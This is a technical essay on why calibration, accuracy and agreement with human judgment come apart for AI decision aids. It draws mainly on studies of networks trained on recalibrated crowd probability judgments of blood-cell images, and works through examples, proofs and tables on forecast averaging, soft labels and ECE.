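Deltadahl and colleagues conclude that CytoDiffusion quantifies uncertainty better than clinical experts do. The comparison favours the model in one respect, because its confidence varies continuously while the experts had only four levels. In the 2024 version, the experts mostly reported high confidence, which limits how well their average can distinguish hard cells from easy ones. Experts who gave probabilities from 0% to 100% might have done better.

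The way the images were relabelled may also have improved CytoDiffusion's own curve. While preparing the dataset, the researchers sent 816 images to two further experts because a version of the model had classified them differently from their original labels, and 407 of the labels changed. Wrong labels that matched the model's classification got no such review. This doesn't affect the 200 common images used for the experts' curves in the 2024 version, because the researchers left them out of the review.

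## Why the three properties diverge

An aid that copied people perfectly would also be calibrated if people's probabilities were right. Let π(x) be the share of blasts among all cells that look exactly like image x to the aid, and let h(x) be the average probability of a blast that people give to that image. Calibration and agreement coincide when

h(x) = π(x) for every image x.

If this holds, every cell to which a copying aid gives a 70% probability of being a blast belongs to a type of which 70% are blasts, so 70% of all the cells given that probability are blasts. Copying then also minimizes the aid's expected Brier score, which is lowest for each image when the aid reports π(x).

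A calibrated aid can still disagree with people. For example, an aid that gives the base rate for every cell is calibrated but agrees with hardly anyone. People can also be calibrated as a group without meeting the condition. Suppose there are two equally common types of cell, and 95% of one type and 45% of the other are blasts. A crowd gives every cell a 70% chance of being a blast. Overall, 70% are blasts, so an aid that copies the crowd is calibrated and agrees with it perfectly. An aid that can tell the two types apart should give 95% for one and 45% for the other. This aid is also calibrated, and its accuracy is 75% instead of 70%, but it disagrees with the crowd on every cell.

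The condition also depends on what information the aid has. A doctor who knows the patient's other test results may rightly put the probability that a cell belongs to a given class at 90%, while an aid with only the photograph rightly puts it at 70%, and both can be calibrated. In the blood-cell studies, annotators and networks are given the same photographs, and the condition fails for a different reason. Since the experts agreed on every image, cells that look the same should nearly always have the same class. π(x) should therefore be close to 0 or 1, but the annotators' average probabilities are often far from either.

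### An aid that is better than the people

Suppose a crowd gives 70% to its favoured class on each of 100 images, and that class is right on 94 of them. A network that copies the crowd exactly is 94% accurate but states a confidence of 70%, so it understates its reliability by 24 percentage points. Recalibration raises its confidence to 94% on every image. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the crowd then rises from zero to

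0.70 ln(0.70/0.94) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.06) = 0.28 nats.

Nats are the units that result from using natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, and 0.28 nats equals 0.40 bits.

| | Copies the crowd | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on every image | 70% | 94% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 94% |
| ECE, computed on confidence | 0.24 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.114 | 0.056 |
| KL divergence from the crowd | 0 | 0.28 nats |
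| Total variation distance from the crowd | 0 | 0.24 |
| Images on which a user with an 80% threshold acts | 0 | 100 |

No intermediate confidence can match both the network's reliability and the crowd's judgment. At 80%, for instance, the network's confidence is 14 points below its reliability and 10 points above the crowd's 70%. The two gaps add up to 24 points for any confidence between 70% and 94%. *Harnessing Human Uncertainty* found a trade-off of this kind in networks trained on real judgments.

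The last row of the table matters most to a user. Suppose the user gains one unit by acting on a correct classification and loses four by acting on a wrong one, so acting is worthwhile only if the classification is more than 80% likely to be correct. The copying network reports 70% confidence, so the user never acts and gains nothing. The recalibrated network reports 94%, so the user acts on all 100 images and gains 94 − 6 × 4 = 70 units. The two versions lead to the same actions if the threshold is below 70% or above 94%. A user could learn from experience that the copying network is right 94% of the time when it reports 70%, but only after seeing the true class of many cells.

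A crowd can be much more reliable than its probabilities imply because its members' mistakes partly cancel out. If thirteen people vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the true class gets 70% of the votes on average, but the majority is right about 94% of the time. The average vote share, read as a probability, matches one voter's accuracy and so understates the majority's. Real annotators share some of their mistakes, so each extra vote adds less, but the gap can still be large. Epping and colleagues studied skilled annotators on a medical labelling app. Individuals were about 69% accurate, while the whole crowd's labels were 96.7% accurate after the researchers recalibrated each person's judgments.

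An aid that matches human uncertainty can be miscalibrated even when the humans are experts rather than a crowd. Freeman (2025), in *Generative AI model detects blood cell abnormalities*, reports that the AI model CytoDiffusion characterises blood cells more accurately than human experts. If the experts' uncertainty suits their own accuracy, a more accurate aid that matched it would understate its reliability.

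### Copying over-extreme people

Copying can also make an aid too confident. Where novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* gave a 90% chance of a blast, about 65% would have been right. An aid that reproduced these judgments would overstate the chance by 25 points. The user with the 80% threshold would act on all such cells, gaining 65 units and losing 140 for every hundred. Recalibrating the aid to 65% would prevent the loss but move it 0.17 nats away from the novices.

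People's judgments can also be biased towards one class. The skilled annotators on the labelling app tended to overestimate the chance that a cell was a blast. When Epping and colleagues averaged their uncorrected judgments and applied a 50% cut-off, the labels were right for every blast but for only 77% of the other cells. Most of the annotators who gave an occupation worked or studied in a medical field, and Epping and colleagues suggest that they preferred a false alarm to a missed cancer. If so, their probabilities already included some caution. A doctor who relied on an aid that copied these probabilities, and also used a low threshold to avoid missing cancers, would then be allowing for the same risk twice.

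### Why averages are under-extreme

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated, provided that each forecast has some weight. An aid that copies a group's average forecast can therefore be uncalibrated even if each person in the group is well calibrated.

Suppose two readers estimate the probability that a cell is a blast, one from the nucleus and the other from the surrounding cytoplasm. Half of the cells are blasts. Each reader always gives 80% or 20%, and each is calibrated. Their mistakes are independent within each class. When both give 80%, each reader's evidence favours "blast" by 4 to 1, so the combined odds are 16 to 1 and about 94% of these cells are blasts. The average forecast is still 80%. When both give 20%, the average is 20%, but only about 6% of the cells are blasts. When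 they differ, the average is 50%, which is correct.

To prove the general case, let p₁ and p₂ be two calibrated forecasts, m their simple average and Y the outcome, and let E denote an average over all cells.

1. Among the cells to which the first reader gives a particular probability, the average of Y equals that probability. Hence E[p₁Y] = E[p₁²], and likewise E[p₂Y] = E[p₂²].
2. It follows that E[mY] = ½E[p₁²] + ½E[p₂²].
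3. By algebra, ½p₁² + ½p₂² = m² + ¼(p₁ − p₂)².
4. Therefore E[m(Y − m)] = ¼E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If m were calibrated, the left side would be zero and the two forecasts would always be equal. When they differ, the left side is positive. Each forecast matches the base rate on average, so the errors Y − m average zero over all the cells. A positive left side therefore means that blasts tend to be more common than m where m is high and less common than m where it is low, so the average is under-extreme.

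*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the average's Brier score is better than its probabilities imply by exactly 2D, where D is the forecasters' expected disagreement. For two equally weighted forecasts, D is the right side of step 4. In the example, D is 0.029, so the average scores 0.131, whereas a calibrated forecast with the same probabilities would score 0.189. The average also beats each reader's score of 0.160 by D. Disagreement therefore makes the average a better forecast but a less calibrated one.

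The effect can be much larger with more readers. If eight independent readers give 80% and two give 20%, the average is 68%, but the combined odds of a blast are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. These odds are so high largely because the readers are assumed to be independent. Readers who all rely on the same feature add little information to one another's estimates. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* likewise states that averages tend towards underconfidence as forecasters become more diverse.

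Readers who are too extreme introduce an error in the opposite direction. Suppose the same two readers give 95% and 5% where 80% and 20% would be right. When both give 95%, their average is 95%, close to the correct 94%, because the two errors happen to cancel. If the readers always agreed because they used the same feature, the average of 95% would be 15 points too high. An average of human judgments can therefore be too extreme, too moderate or about right, and the only way to tell is to check it against cases with known outcomes.

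Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the average even when every forecaster is already calibrated. Their method passes the average through a flexible curve fitted to past outcomes. For the two calibrated readers, the LLO function with α = 2 and β = 0 is enough. It turns 80% into 94% and 20% into 6%, and leaves 50% unchanged. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extends the analysis from single events to forecasts of quantities. Hora had proved in 2004 that mixing two different calibrated forecasts of a quantity produces an uncalibrated one.

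### When there is no single right answer

So far, each cell has had a true class, which the people may or may not have identified. Baan and colleagues consider tasks in which competent people disagree and neither side is wrong. They argue that a classifier should count as perfectly calibrated if it gives each answer exactly the probability that people choose it. Such a classifier is not perfectly calibrated under the usual measure.

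One of their examples comes from ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with 100 votes each. The first sentence describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the second states that she is sewing. Of the 100 annotators, 35 judged that the second sentence followed from the first, 34 that it contradicted it and 31 that it did neither. The majority label is therefore "follows", by one vote, and a model that reproduces the votes gives it a probability of 35%. The usual procedure treats the majority label as the truth, so the model's answer counts as correct, and over many such pairs the model would appear severely underconfident. To be calibrated under this procedure, it would have to give 100% to the majority label, even though 65 of the annotators did not choose it.

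Baan and colleagues tested this with an "oracle", a hypothetical classifier that outputs the exact vote shares. Its accuracy against the majority labels is 100% by construction, but its ECE on about 1,500 pairs was 0.25. RoBERTa had a lower ECE, 0.14, although it was only 74% accurate and matched the votes far less closely. They then applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, choosing the temperature on the test set to find the method's best possible result. ECE fell to 0.03, but the average total variation distance from the votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling reduced the number of predictions that were far from the vote shares, but also the number that matched them almost exactly. On average, the model went from being more certain than people to being less certain.

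The oracle experiment shows that low ECE against majority labels is a poor guide to how well a model represents disagreement. It is weaker evidence about how common this problem is, because the dataset's pairs were selected for low agreement, with at most three of five earlier annotators agreeing on each. On a dataset with little disagreement, the oracle's ECE would be close to zero.

Several later papers take the same side. Pavlovic and colleagues consider ECE unsuitable for tasks where people's labels vary. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that where annotators legitimately disagree, for example about whether a request is polite, the distribution of their answers is itself the ground truth.

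The conflict comes from the choice of outcome, Y. The oracle is miscalibrated if Y is the majority answer, but calibrated if Y is the answer of one annotator drawn at random, since 35% of the annotators choose "follows" for the sentence about the loom. In the second case, π(x) is the vote share, so the condition for calibration and agreement to coincide holds by definition.

Many medical tasks have an outcome that does not depend on anyone's opinion. For example, a biopsy may later show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer. The patient wants to know the chance of cancer, not how radiologists would vote. If radiologists split evenly on whether a type of scan shows cancer, but 90% of patients with such scans turn out to have it, an aid that gives a 50% chance matches the radiologists' disagreement but understates the patient's risk.

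ECE compares probabilities with frequencies in groups of cases. If an aid gives each of 100 scans a 70% chance of showing cancer and 70 of them do, its ECE is zero, while an aid that gave them 95% would have an ECE of 0.25. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, objects that when a radiologist and an aid both rightly give a scan a 70% chance, ECE penalises the aid whenever the biopsy finds no cancer. Leznik accepts that the penalty for correct probabilities vanishes as the number of biopsies grows, though ECE can still misrank models when samples are small.

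A larger test set does not reduce the penalty when the labels come from rounding probabilities up or down. In Leznik's simulation, a model with exactly the right probabilities had an ECE of about 0.115 against such labels, whether the test set had 500 cases or 10,000. Majority voting rounds in the same way, which is why the oracle fails. Leznik's proposed measure replaces the observed frequency in each bin with the average probability that the labels give. This works if those probabilities are right. If they came from novices whose estimates were too extreme, an aid that copied their 90% estimate would get a perfect score even though only 65% of the cells were blasts.

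Classifying blood cells falls between the two kinds of task. A patient's leukaemia can be confirmed in other ways, but the class of a single photographed cell usually rests on expert judgment. This is true of the images used by Trueblood's group and of the larger set in *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, in which at least two experts labelled each of the 16,027 images and a third settled disagreements. Baan and colleagues' objection is weak for images on which every expert agrees, because scoring against the experts' label then counts no expert as wrong. It is much stronger for disputed cells, which Trueblood's group left out.

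### What recalibration can repair

A strictly increasing recalibration curve can correct consistent errors in an aid's probabilities without changing the order of the cases, as it did for the network in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*. The effect on agreement depends on how the aid's probabilities compare with people's judgments. If they already match, any change reduces agreement. An aid trained on hard labels, however, may be more certain than its accuracy justifies and more certain than the annotators, so the same correction can improve both calibration and agreement, as it did for RoBERTa. RoBERTa's gain was small because one curve adjusts all cases with the same probability in the same way. It cannot lower the model's certainty about a sentence pair that divides people while raising it for another pair, with the same probability, on which they agree.

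Recalibration does not have to destroy information about how people divide, either. In the 100-image example, anyone who knows the recalibration curve can convert the 94% back into the crowd's 70%. A single output can then be read on two scales, one for the chance of being right and one for how the crowd divides. This works only if cases with the same chance of being right also divide people equally. A network may be 94% reliable both on a cell that everyone finds easy and on one that confuses most readers. The recalibrated output is then 94% for both cells, and no curve can recover the difference between them.

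### Reporting two numbers

An aid could instead report its chance of being right alongside the expected spread of human opinion. For a cell, it might give a 94% chance that "blast" is correct and estimate that 70% of readers would choose it. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) argues for separating the two. When a model's probabilities are split evenly between answers, people may find all of them plausible, or the model may not have learned enough to choose between them. The paper recommends using the model's probabilities for the variation in people's answers and representing doubt about the model another way, such as with a separate module that learns to predict the model's errors. Other options are to compare several models' predictions or check how far a new case lies from the training data.

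The two numbers could point to different actions, as these invented combinations show.

| Chance that the aid is right | Readers expected to choose the same class as one another | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 95% | Accept the classification |
| 94% | 70% | Accept it, but expect some colleagues to object |
| 60% | 95% | Ask a person, who will probably find the cell easy |
| 60% | 55% | Seek further tests, since another reader may not settle it |

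The spread also seems easier to predict directly than to derive from a classifier. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, trained models to identify patients over whom doctors were likely to disagree. A model that predicted an uncertainty score from the patient's data did better than one that first predicted the diagnosis and then calculated uncertainty from its probabilities. They support this with a theoretical result and tests on a large medical imaging task. This fits Mimori and colleagues' point that the average vote alone does not determine how often two raters differ.

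The main practical obstacle is data, because learning the spread of opinion requires several judgments per case. Baan, Fernández and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many judgments are enough and that careless answers are hard to separate from real differences of opinion. A single distribution may also misrepresent a population with distinct subgroups, such as hospitals with different criteria for "blast". The second number would need its own calibration test, and it could be unreliable on the same unfamiliar cells as the first. In the third row of the table, the claim that people will find the cell easy is useful only if the aid can predict this for a kind of cell it classifies badly.

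Whether the second number would change a decision also depends on the accuracy of the person who disagrees. Suppose the user with the 80% threshold has an aid that is 94% likely to be right, and a novice colleague who is right 70% of the time disagrees with it. If the colleague's mistakes are independent of the aid's, the aid's chance of being right falls to about 87%. The user should still act, so there was no need to know in advance that novices often disagree. If the colleague is instead an expert who is right 90% of the time, the aid's chance of being right falls to about 64%, and the user should wait. For this user, a forecast of expert disagreement could therefore make a second opinion worth getting.

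## Training on recalibrated human judgments: the blood-cell studies

A decision aid trained on people's probability judgments learns their errors too. Trueblood's group therefore corrects the judgments before training on them, and two of its 2026 papers test whether this works. In their paper on crowdsourcing, Epping and colleagues converted the corrected judgments to hard labels and measured accuracy. In *Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems*, the same researchers kept the probabilities as soft labels and also measured calibration and agreement with experts.

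### From a judgment to a trained network

The full procedure has six steps.

1. Annotators look at one cell at a time and state the probability, from 0% to 100%, that it is a blast. Their reward depends on the squared error of their answers, the quantity that the Brier score averages, so they do best by stating what they really believe.
2. Some of the images have known answers. For each annotator separately, the researchers fit the α and β of the LLO function to the judgments on those images.
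3. The fitted curve converts the same annotator's judgments on all the other images.
4. The researchers average the recalibrated judgments for each image.
5. They may recalibrate again, this time fitting a single LLO curve to the crowd's averages on the images with known answers and applying it to the rest.
6. They train a network on the result.

For the hard-label paper, Epping and colleagues left out step 5 and cut the averages at 50%.

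The network is GoogLeNet, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. It already responds to edges, textures and shapes, so a few hundred cells are enough to adapt it. Training lowers the cross-entropy between its output and the crowd's label. The researchers split the cells into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested every part. The network accuracies from this paper measure agreement with the pathologists' labels on these held-out cells.

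### How recalibration weights the annotators

Step 4 gives every annotator equal weight, but recalibration still gives good annotators more influence on the average. Suppose three annotators judge a cell that isn't a blast.

| Annotator | Stated probability of blast | α (with β = 0) | Recalibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, barely better than chance | 98% | 0.1 | 60% |
| B, well calibrated | 35% | 1 | 35% |
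| C, too cautious | 30% | 2 | 16% |
| Average | 54% | | 37% |

The raw average gives the wrong label because one confident guesser outweighs two better judges. Recalibration moves A's answer most of the way back to 50% and C's further from it. The average then falls below 50%, which gives the right label, even though all three annotators stay on the same side of 50%. Recalibration can therefore make a crowd's label more accurate without making any individual annotator more accurate.

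A short calculation shows how closely this resembles explicit weighting. When β is 0 and a judgment is not too far from 50%,

f(p) ≈ ½ + (α/4) · logit p.

The average of several recalibrated judgments is then above 50% roughly when

Σᵢ αᵢ · logit pᵢ > 0,

which is a weighted vote with α as the weight. If the annotators err independently and blasts are as common as other cells, the sum is also the log-odds of a blast given everyone's evidence. For choosing a class, averaging recalibrated judgments therefore comes close to the best possible rule. The approximation gets worse for extreme judgments, because a recalibrated probability can't go beyond 0 or 1 however strong the evidence.

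Other methods explicitly weight annotators by their past accuracy, or keep only the best ones. Epping and colleagues argue that weighting requires more known answers and a decision about how to turn a record into a weight. Keeping only the better half of the annotators means collecting twice as many judgments. Epping and colleagues did not try these methods on the blood cells. Hegeman and Trueblood (2024), in *Recalibrated Wisdom of Crowds in Detection of AI-Generated Images*, compared them on another task, telling real faces from AI-generated ones. People make the same mistakes on this task, and in earlier data they classified AI-generated White faces correctly only 31.5% of the time, well below chance. The plain average failed, weighting by accuracy helped somewhat, and recalibration succeeded with only 32 images whose answers were known. Hegeman and Trueblood did not train a network on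 the labels, so their study supports only steps 1 to 4.

### Two experiments with hard labels

Epping and colleagues first recruited 400 novices through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept 360 after removing the fastest and slowest. Each novice studied 16 screens of four labelled cells, made 24 practice judgments with feedback and then made 120 judgments without it. Twenty of those 120 judgments were on images set aside for fitting the LLO function. The other 100 were on images from a separate set of 489, each of which received about 74 judgments in total.

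The other experiment used DiagnosUs, an app where people annotate medical images to compete for small prizes. Of the 175 participants, 97 gave yes/no votes and 78 gave probabilities. One image in three had a known answer, which the app showed after each response. The app normally trains and scores its users this way, so recalibration needed no extra work from them. The researchers made labels for 300 images, with about 52 probability judgments or 62 votes for each.

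The table gives the percentage of correct crowd labels and the average accuracy of the networks trained on them.

| Annotators and type of label | Labels, 5 per image | Labels, 9 per image | Labels, all | Networks, 5 per image | Networks, 9 per image | Networks, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, raw probabilities | 73.5 | 76.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 86.0 |
| Novices, recalibrated | 77.8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 86.9 |
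| App users, yes/no votes | 78.8 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 89.7 |
| App users, raw probabilities | 79.5 | 82.6 | 88.3 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 89.2 |
| App users, recalibrated | 83.6 | 89.0 | 96.7 | 89.5 | 92.6 | 96.0 |

Recalibration improved the labels and the networks at every number of judgments. Individual accuracy hardly changed, going from 65.3% to 65.4% among the novices and from 68.7% to 68.2% among the app users.

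Recalibration considerably reduced the number of judgments needed per image. With novices, networks trained on nine recalibrated judgments per image were as accurate as those trained on all 74 raw ones. With app users, five recalibrated judgments did about as well as 52 raw ones or 62 votes.

Many of the networks are more accurate than the labels they learned from. For example, labels based on five raw novice judgments were 73.5% accurate, while networks trained on them were 81.1% accurate. When a network fits features common to many cells, errors that vary at random from cell to cell tend to cancel, but errors that the annotators share do not. This is probably one reason a gain of 3.5 percentage points in the novices' labels became a gain of only 0.9 points in the networks.

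The 0.9-point difference amounts to about four of the 489 cells. The narrow 95% confidence intervals, 85.7–86.3% for raw labels and 86.5–87.3% for recalibrated ones, come from repeated training runs on the same images with the same annotators. They don't show how much the difference would vary with new images or annotators. The app users' gain of 6.8 points, about 20 of 300 cells, is much harder to attribute to the choice of cells.

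Epping and colleagues had also preregistered a different analysis for the novice experiment, which was to test how recalibrating crowd averages affects ECE. They turned to individual recalibration after finding that it worked better than expected. The app experiment wasn't preregistered, but it used different annotators and found a larger effect, which makes a chance result unlikely.

### Where the extra accuracy came from

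Recalibration made the novices' labels more accurate overall, with far fewer errors on blasts but more on other cells. When all the judgments counted, the raw labels were wrong for 47 blasts and 43 other cells, while the recalibrated labels were wrong for 13 blasts and 60 other cells. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this trade-off, which may be a good one for a laboratory worried about missed leukaemia.

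The app users tended to overestimate the chance of a blast, and all 35 of their wrong raw labels were on non-blasts. After recalibration, ten labels were wrong, nine on non-blasts and one on a blast.

Giving better annotators more weight and removing a bias that most annotators share can therefore both improve the labels. The novices' β values centred on zero, so their gain probably comes more from weighting. Much of the app users' larger gain must come from removing the shared bias, and simply raising the cut-off for the whole crowd might have fixed many of the same labels. Epping and colleagues offer another, compatible explanation for the difference between the experiments. The app users were more accurate on the images used for fitting (69.5%, against 62.9% for the novices), which gave the LLO function better data.

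The app users' raw probabilities and yes/no votes produced almost equally accurate labels. Raw probabilities had done better in an earlier experiment. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing a labeled dataset using binary choices versus probability judgments*, had 200 novices vote on blood cells and another 200 give probabilities. Individuals were 66.3% accurate in both groups, but the crowd labels were 82.9% accurate with votes and 88.2% with probabilities. The studies suggest that raw probabilities sometimes improve labels. Recalibration improved them in both of the later experiments.

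### How many known answers it takes

Recalibration requires images whose true class is known, and in medicine these are expensive. Epping and colleagues refitted the novices' LLO functions with fewer of these images, half of them blasts in each case. The crowd labels were 81.6% accurate with no recalibration, 82.6% with two known answers per annotator, 84.8% with six and 85.2% with ten. An annotator who labels 100 new images would need to judge only six known ones as well to provide most of the benefit. The app users' results also levelled off at around ten known answers, although the main analysis used an average of 111 judgments per user.

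Six judgments are far too few to measure an annotator's calibration, but they still help. With two judgments, most of the fitted curves had α and β near zero, which turns every answer into 50%. An annotator whose answers are all 50% doesn't affect which side of 50% the average falls on, so the method in effect drops most of the crowd, and it drops good annotators about as often as bad ones. With six judgments, it drops far fewer people, and it drops the poorly calibrated ones more often than the rest. A hard label depends only on which side of 50% the average falls on, so this is enough to improve it. A soft label also depends on how far the average is from 50%, so six judgments may not be enough for one. The novices' recalibrated judgments did become better calibrated as the number of judgments used for recalibration rose from two to ten.

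The count also excludes the labelled cells used to train the novices. Their practice images came from the same 489 images they later judged, so some novices may have remembered answers, although this would help the raw and recalibrated labels alike. On the app, users got no feedback on the 300 images the researchers wanted to label.

### When blasts are rare

Both experiments used roughly equal numbers of blasts and other cells. In practice, abnormal cells are usually rare, and people who expect few positives say "no" more often and so miss more of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed the judgments of Vanderbilt undergraduates who had classified blood cells with the proportion of blasts set at several levels. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the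 average student missed 51.1% of them. Groups of seven students deciding by majority vote missed even more, because a majority vote amplifies an error more than half the voters tend to make.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 DiagnosUs users. Blasts appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled and in either 20% or 50% of the images with known answers. Users gave either votes or probabilities, and each crowd label combined nine responses.

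When the feedback also contained 20% blasts, recalibrating individuals' judgments increased the share of blasts they missed to about 60%, from between 35% and 40% for votes and raw probabilities. False alarms fell from between 10% and 15% to about 3%. The averages of these recalibrated judgments missed about 55% of the blasts and had a higher ECE than any other type of label.

The trouble comes from combining a low base rate with a 50% cut-off. If one cell in five is a blast, the odds of a blast are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the cell. An annotator whose evidence favours "blast" by 3 to 1 should give odds of 3 to 4, a probability of 43%, which counts as "non-blast". If nine annotators have evidence this strong and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 3⁹ to 4, or nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of a blast. Yet the average of their probabilities is 43%. The users' averages followed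 this pattern. In one set of labels that Epping and colleagues plot, about 75% of the cells with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

Recalibrating the averages, as in step 5, corrected this. Misses fell to about 9%, false alarms stayed around 3%, and the ECE was the lowest of all the label types. Adding annotators then steadily reduced misses again. Balanced feedback also helped. When blasts made up 50% of the known answers shown to users, their errors were split more evenly between misses and false alarms, even though blasts still made up only 20% of the images to be labelled.

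Individual recalibration is therefore not safe on its own when one class is rare, and the earlier experiments succeeded without step 5 partly because their classes were balanced. The evidence for the remedy is limited because the 750 images show only 300 different cells. The researchers used each of 150 non-blasts in four orientations to make blasts 20% of the images.

### Soft labels and the measured trade-off

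*Harnessing Human Uncertainty* adds soft labels and the comparison with experts. INFORMS, the publisher of the journal *Decision Analysis*, put it online on April 1, 2026. Its two studies use data from DiagnosUs. The researchers made labels from votes, raw probabilities and recalibrated probabilities, tested the effect of step 5, and compared hard labels with soft ones. They measured the networks' agreement with expert judgments from an earlier study by Hasan and co-workers, so the standard came from people other than the annotators whose judgments had trained the networks.

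*Harnessing Human Uncertainty to Train More Accurate and Aligned AI Systems* reports that networks trained on recalibrated soft labels were more accurate and closer to expert judgment, but that there was a trade-off between calibration and agreement. In their crowdsourcing paper, Epping and colleagues found that recalibrating individuals' judgments improved the accuracy of both labels and networks. Step 5 improved accuracy further when the labels came from votes or raw probabilities, and it made every type of label much better calibrated. Training on recalibrated soft labels produced the closer agreement with experts, but it could make the networks' own calibration worse.

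The gain from step 5 implies that the crowds' votes and raw probabilities leaned towards one class, as the app users' probabilities did in the hard-label experiment. This is because a single increasing curve for the whole crowd can change a cell's class only by moving the cell's average across 50%.

The cautious network in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* comes from this study and is about 94% accurate. The researchers trained it on labels that had been through both rounds of recalibration, and it was the most accurate of their networks in the study. It called 53.7% of the 300 cells blasts, although only half were. It made about 18 errors in all, so roughly four in five must have been false alarms.

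Networks trained on hard labels made from all of the app users' recalibrated judgments were 96.0% accurate on 300 cells from the same collection. With only nine judgments per image, they were 92.6% accurate. The 94% accuracy with soft labels therefore does not show that soft labels are better than hard ones, because the comparison depends on how many judgments went into each label. The two papers provide stronger evidence that recalibration improves accuracy with either type of label.

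### Why calibrated labels can give a miscalibrated network

Training on human judgments does not fully explain this network's underconfidence, because step 5 had already adjusted the labels to match the crowd's accuracy. If those labels were well calibrated, a network that reproduced them exactly would be well calibrated too.

Training can add caution of its own. Imagine that half of all cells are blasts and that a network can tell the two classes apart perfectly, but the crowd can't. The crowd's label is 80% for four fifths of the blasts and 20% for the other fifth, and the reverse for non-blasts. These labels are calibrated, since 80% of the cells labelled 80% are blasts. To the network, however, all blasts look alike, and the differences between their labels are noise. It lowers its cross-entropy most by giving every blast the average label:

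0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

By the same calculation, the network gives every non-blast a 32% probability of being a blast. It is more accurate than the labels (100% versus 80%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.32 versus zero). Its probabilities are too moderate because it has averaged the labels of similar cells, and averaging several people's forecasts has the same effect.

The rare-blast experiment provides evidence that calibration is lost during training. Its networks also learned from crowd probabilities, and Epping and colleagues found that the networks had worse ECE than their training labels for all eight types of label. Label noise may not be the only cause, because the researchers also penalised large network weights, which tends to keep outputs moderate, and chose the training settings that best reproduced the crowd's labels on held-out cells. Choosing the settings that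 best predicted the true classes might have led to more extreme outputs.

More informative labels don't always worsen calibration. In the 2023 experiment, Epping and colleagues found that networks trained on labels from probability judgments were more accurate and better calibrated than networks trained on labels from votes. They did not measure agreement with experts, so the experiment cannot show whether the probability-judgment labels increased or reduced it.

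### Recalibrating the network afterwards

Recalibrating the 94% accurate network removed most of its calibration error without changing any of its classifications. Whether it also removed the trade-off depends on how one measures agreement.

Suppose experts give two cells a 70% and an 80% chance of being blasts, and an aid gives the same probabilities. With α = 2, recalibration changes the aid's probabilities to 84% and 94%. This improves the aid's calibration but reduces its agreement with the experts as measured by total variation distance, which rises from zero to 0.14 for each cell. The aid still rates the second cell as more likely to be a blast, so a correlation based only on the order of the cells would stay the same and show no loss of agreement.

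Recalibrating the displayed probability therefore favours calibration over agreement with the expert wherever a well-calibrated probability is more extreme than the expert's. Soft labels may be most valuable for improving how the network ranks the cells, which a recalibration curve cannot change, because they record which blasts people found doubtful, whereas hard labels treat all blasts alike.

A network can have a smaller distance from the experts just because it is more cautious overall, without having learned which cells they doubt. If experts are often unsure, a network that gives moderate probabilities to every cell will be closer to them than a confident one. One could check for this by recalibrating a soft-label network and a hard-label network until both were equally well calibrated, and then comparing each with the experts. If the soft-label network still agreed better, it would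 have learned something about difficulty from its labels that recalibration could not provide.

The choice of images probably makes the conflict look sharper than it would be in a clinic. Epping and colleagues explain that the pathologists originally classified 840 cells and agreed unanimously on 633, and the studies took their images from those 633. A very accurate aid should be nearly certain about these cells, so any doubt it shares with people worsens its calibration. For the other 207, about a quarter of the total, a probability near one half might be both the best estimate of the true class and a fair summary of expert opinion.

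## Training on human soft labels: evidence from other tasks

Outside the blood-cell studies, researchers have trained networks on photographs, handwriting and text that people disagree about, and several report that soft labels improve calibration. The studies differ in what they count as the right answer and in what they compare soft labels with, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the trade-off in *Harnessing Human Uncertainty*.

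### How a soft label changes training

A network computes a raw score zₖ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

mₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Training adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy between the label h and these probabilities:

L = −Σₖ hₖ ln mₖ = −Σₖ hₖ zₖ + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The second form holds because the label's probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating it gives the gradient

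∂L/∂zₖ = mₖ − hₖ.

Training lowers a score whose gradient is positive and raises one whose gradient is negative. Suppose seven of ten annotators call a cell a blast and the network gives it a 90% probability of being one. With the soft label, the gradient for "blast" is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, so training lowers the score. With the hard label, it is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so training raises the score. The gradient reaches zero at 70% with the soft label, but only at 100% with the hard label. No finite score gives a probability of 100%, so hard-label training keeps raising the score, and a network that trains long enough can become nearly certain about a cell that three of the ten annotators classified differently.

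The loss is smallest when the network reproduces the human distribution. Cross-entropy equals the entropy of the label plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the network can change only the divergence. Since ln t is never greater than t − 1,

−KL(h‖m) = Σₖ hₖ ln(mₖ / hₖ) ≤ Σₖ (mₖ − hₖ) = 0.

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when m equals h.

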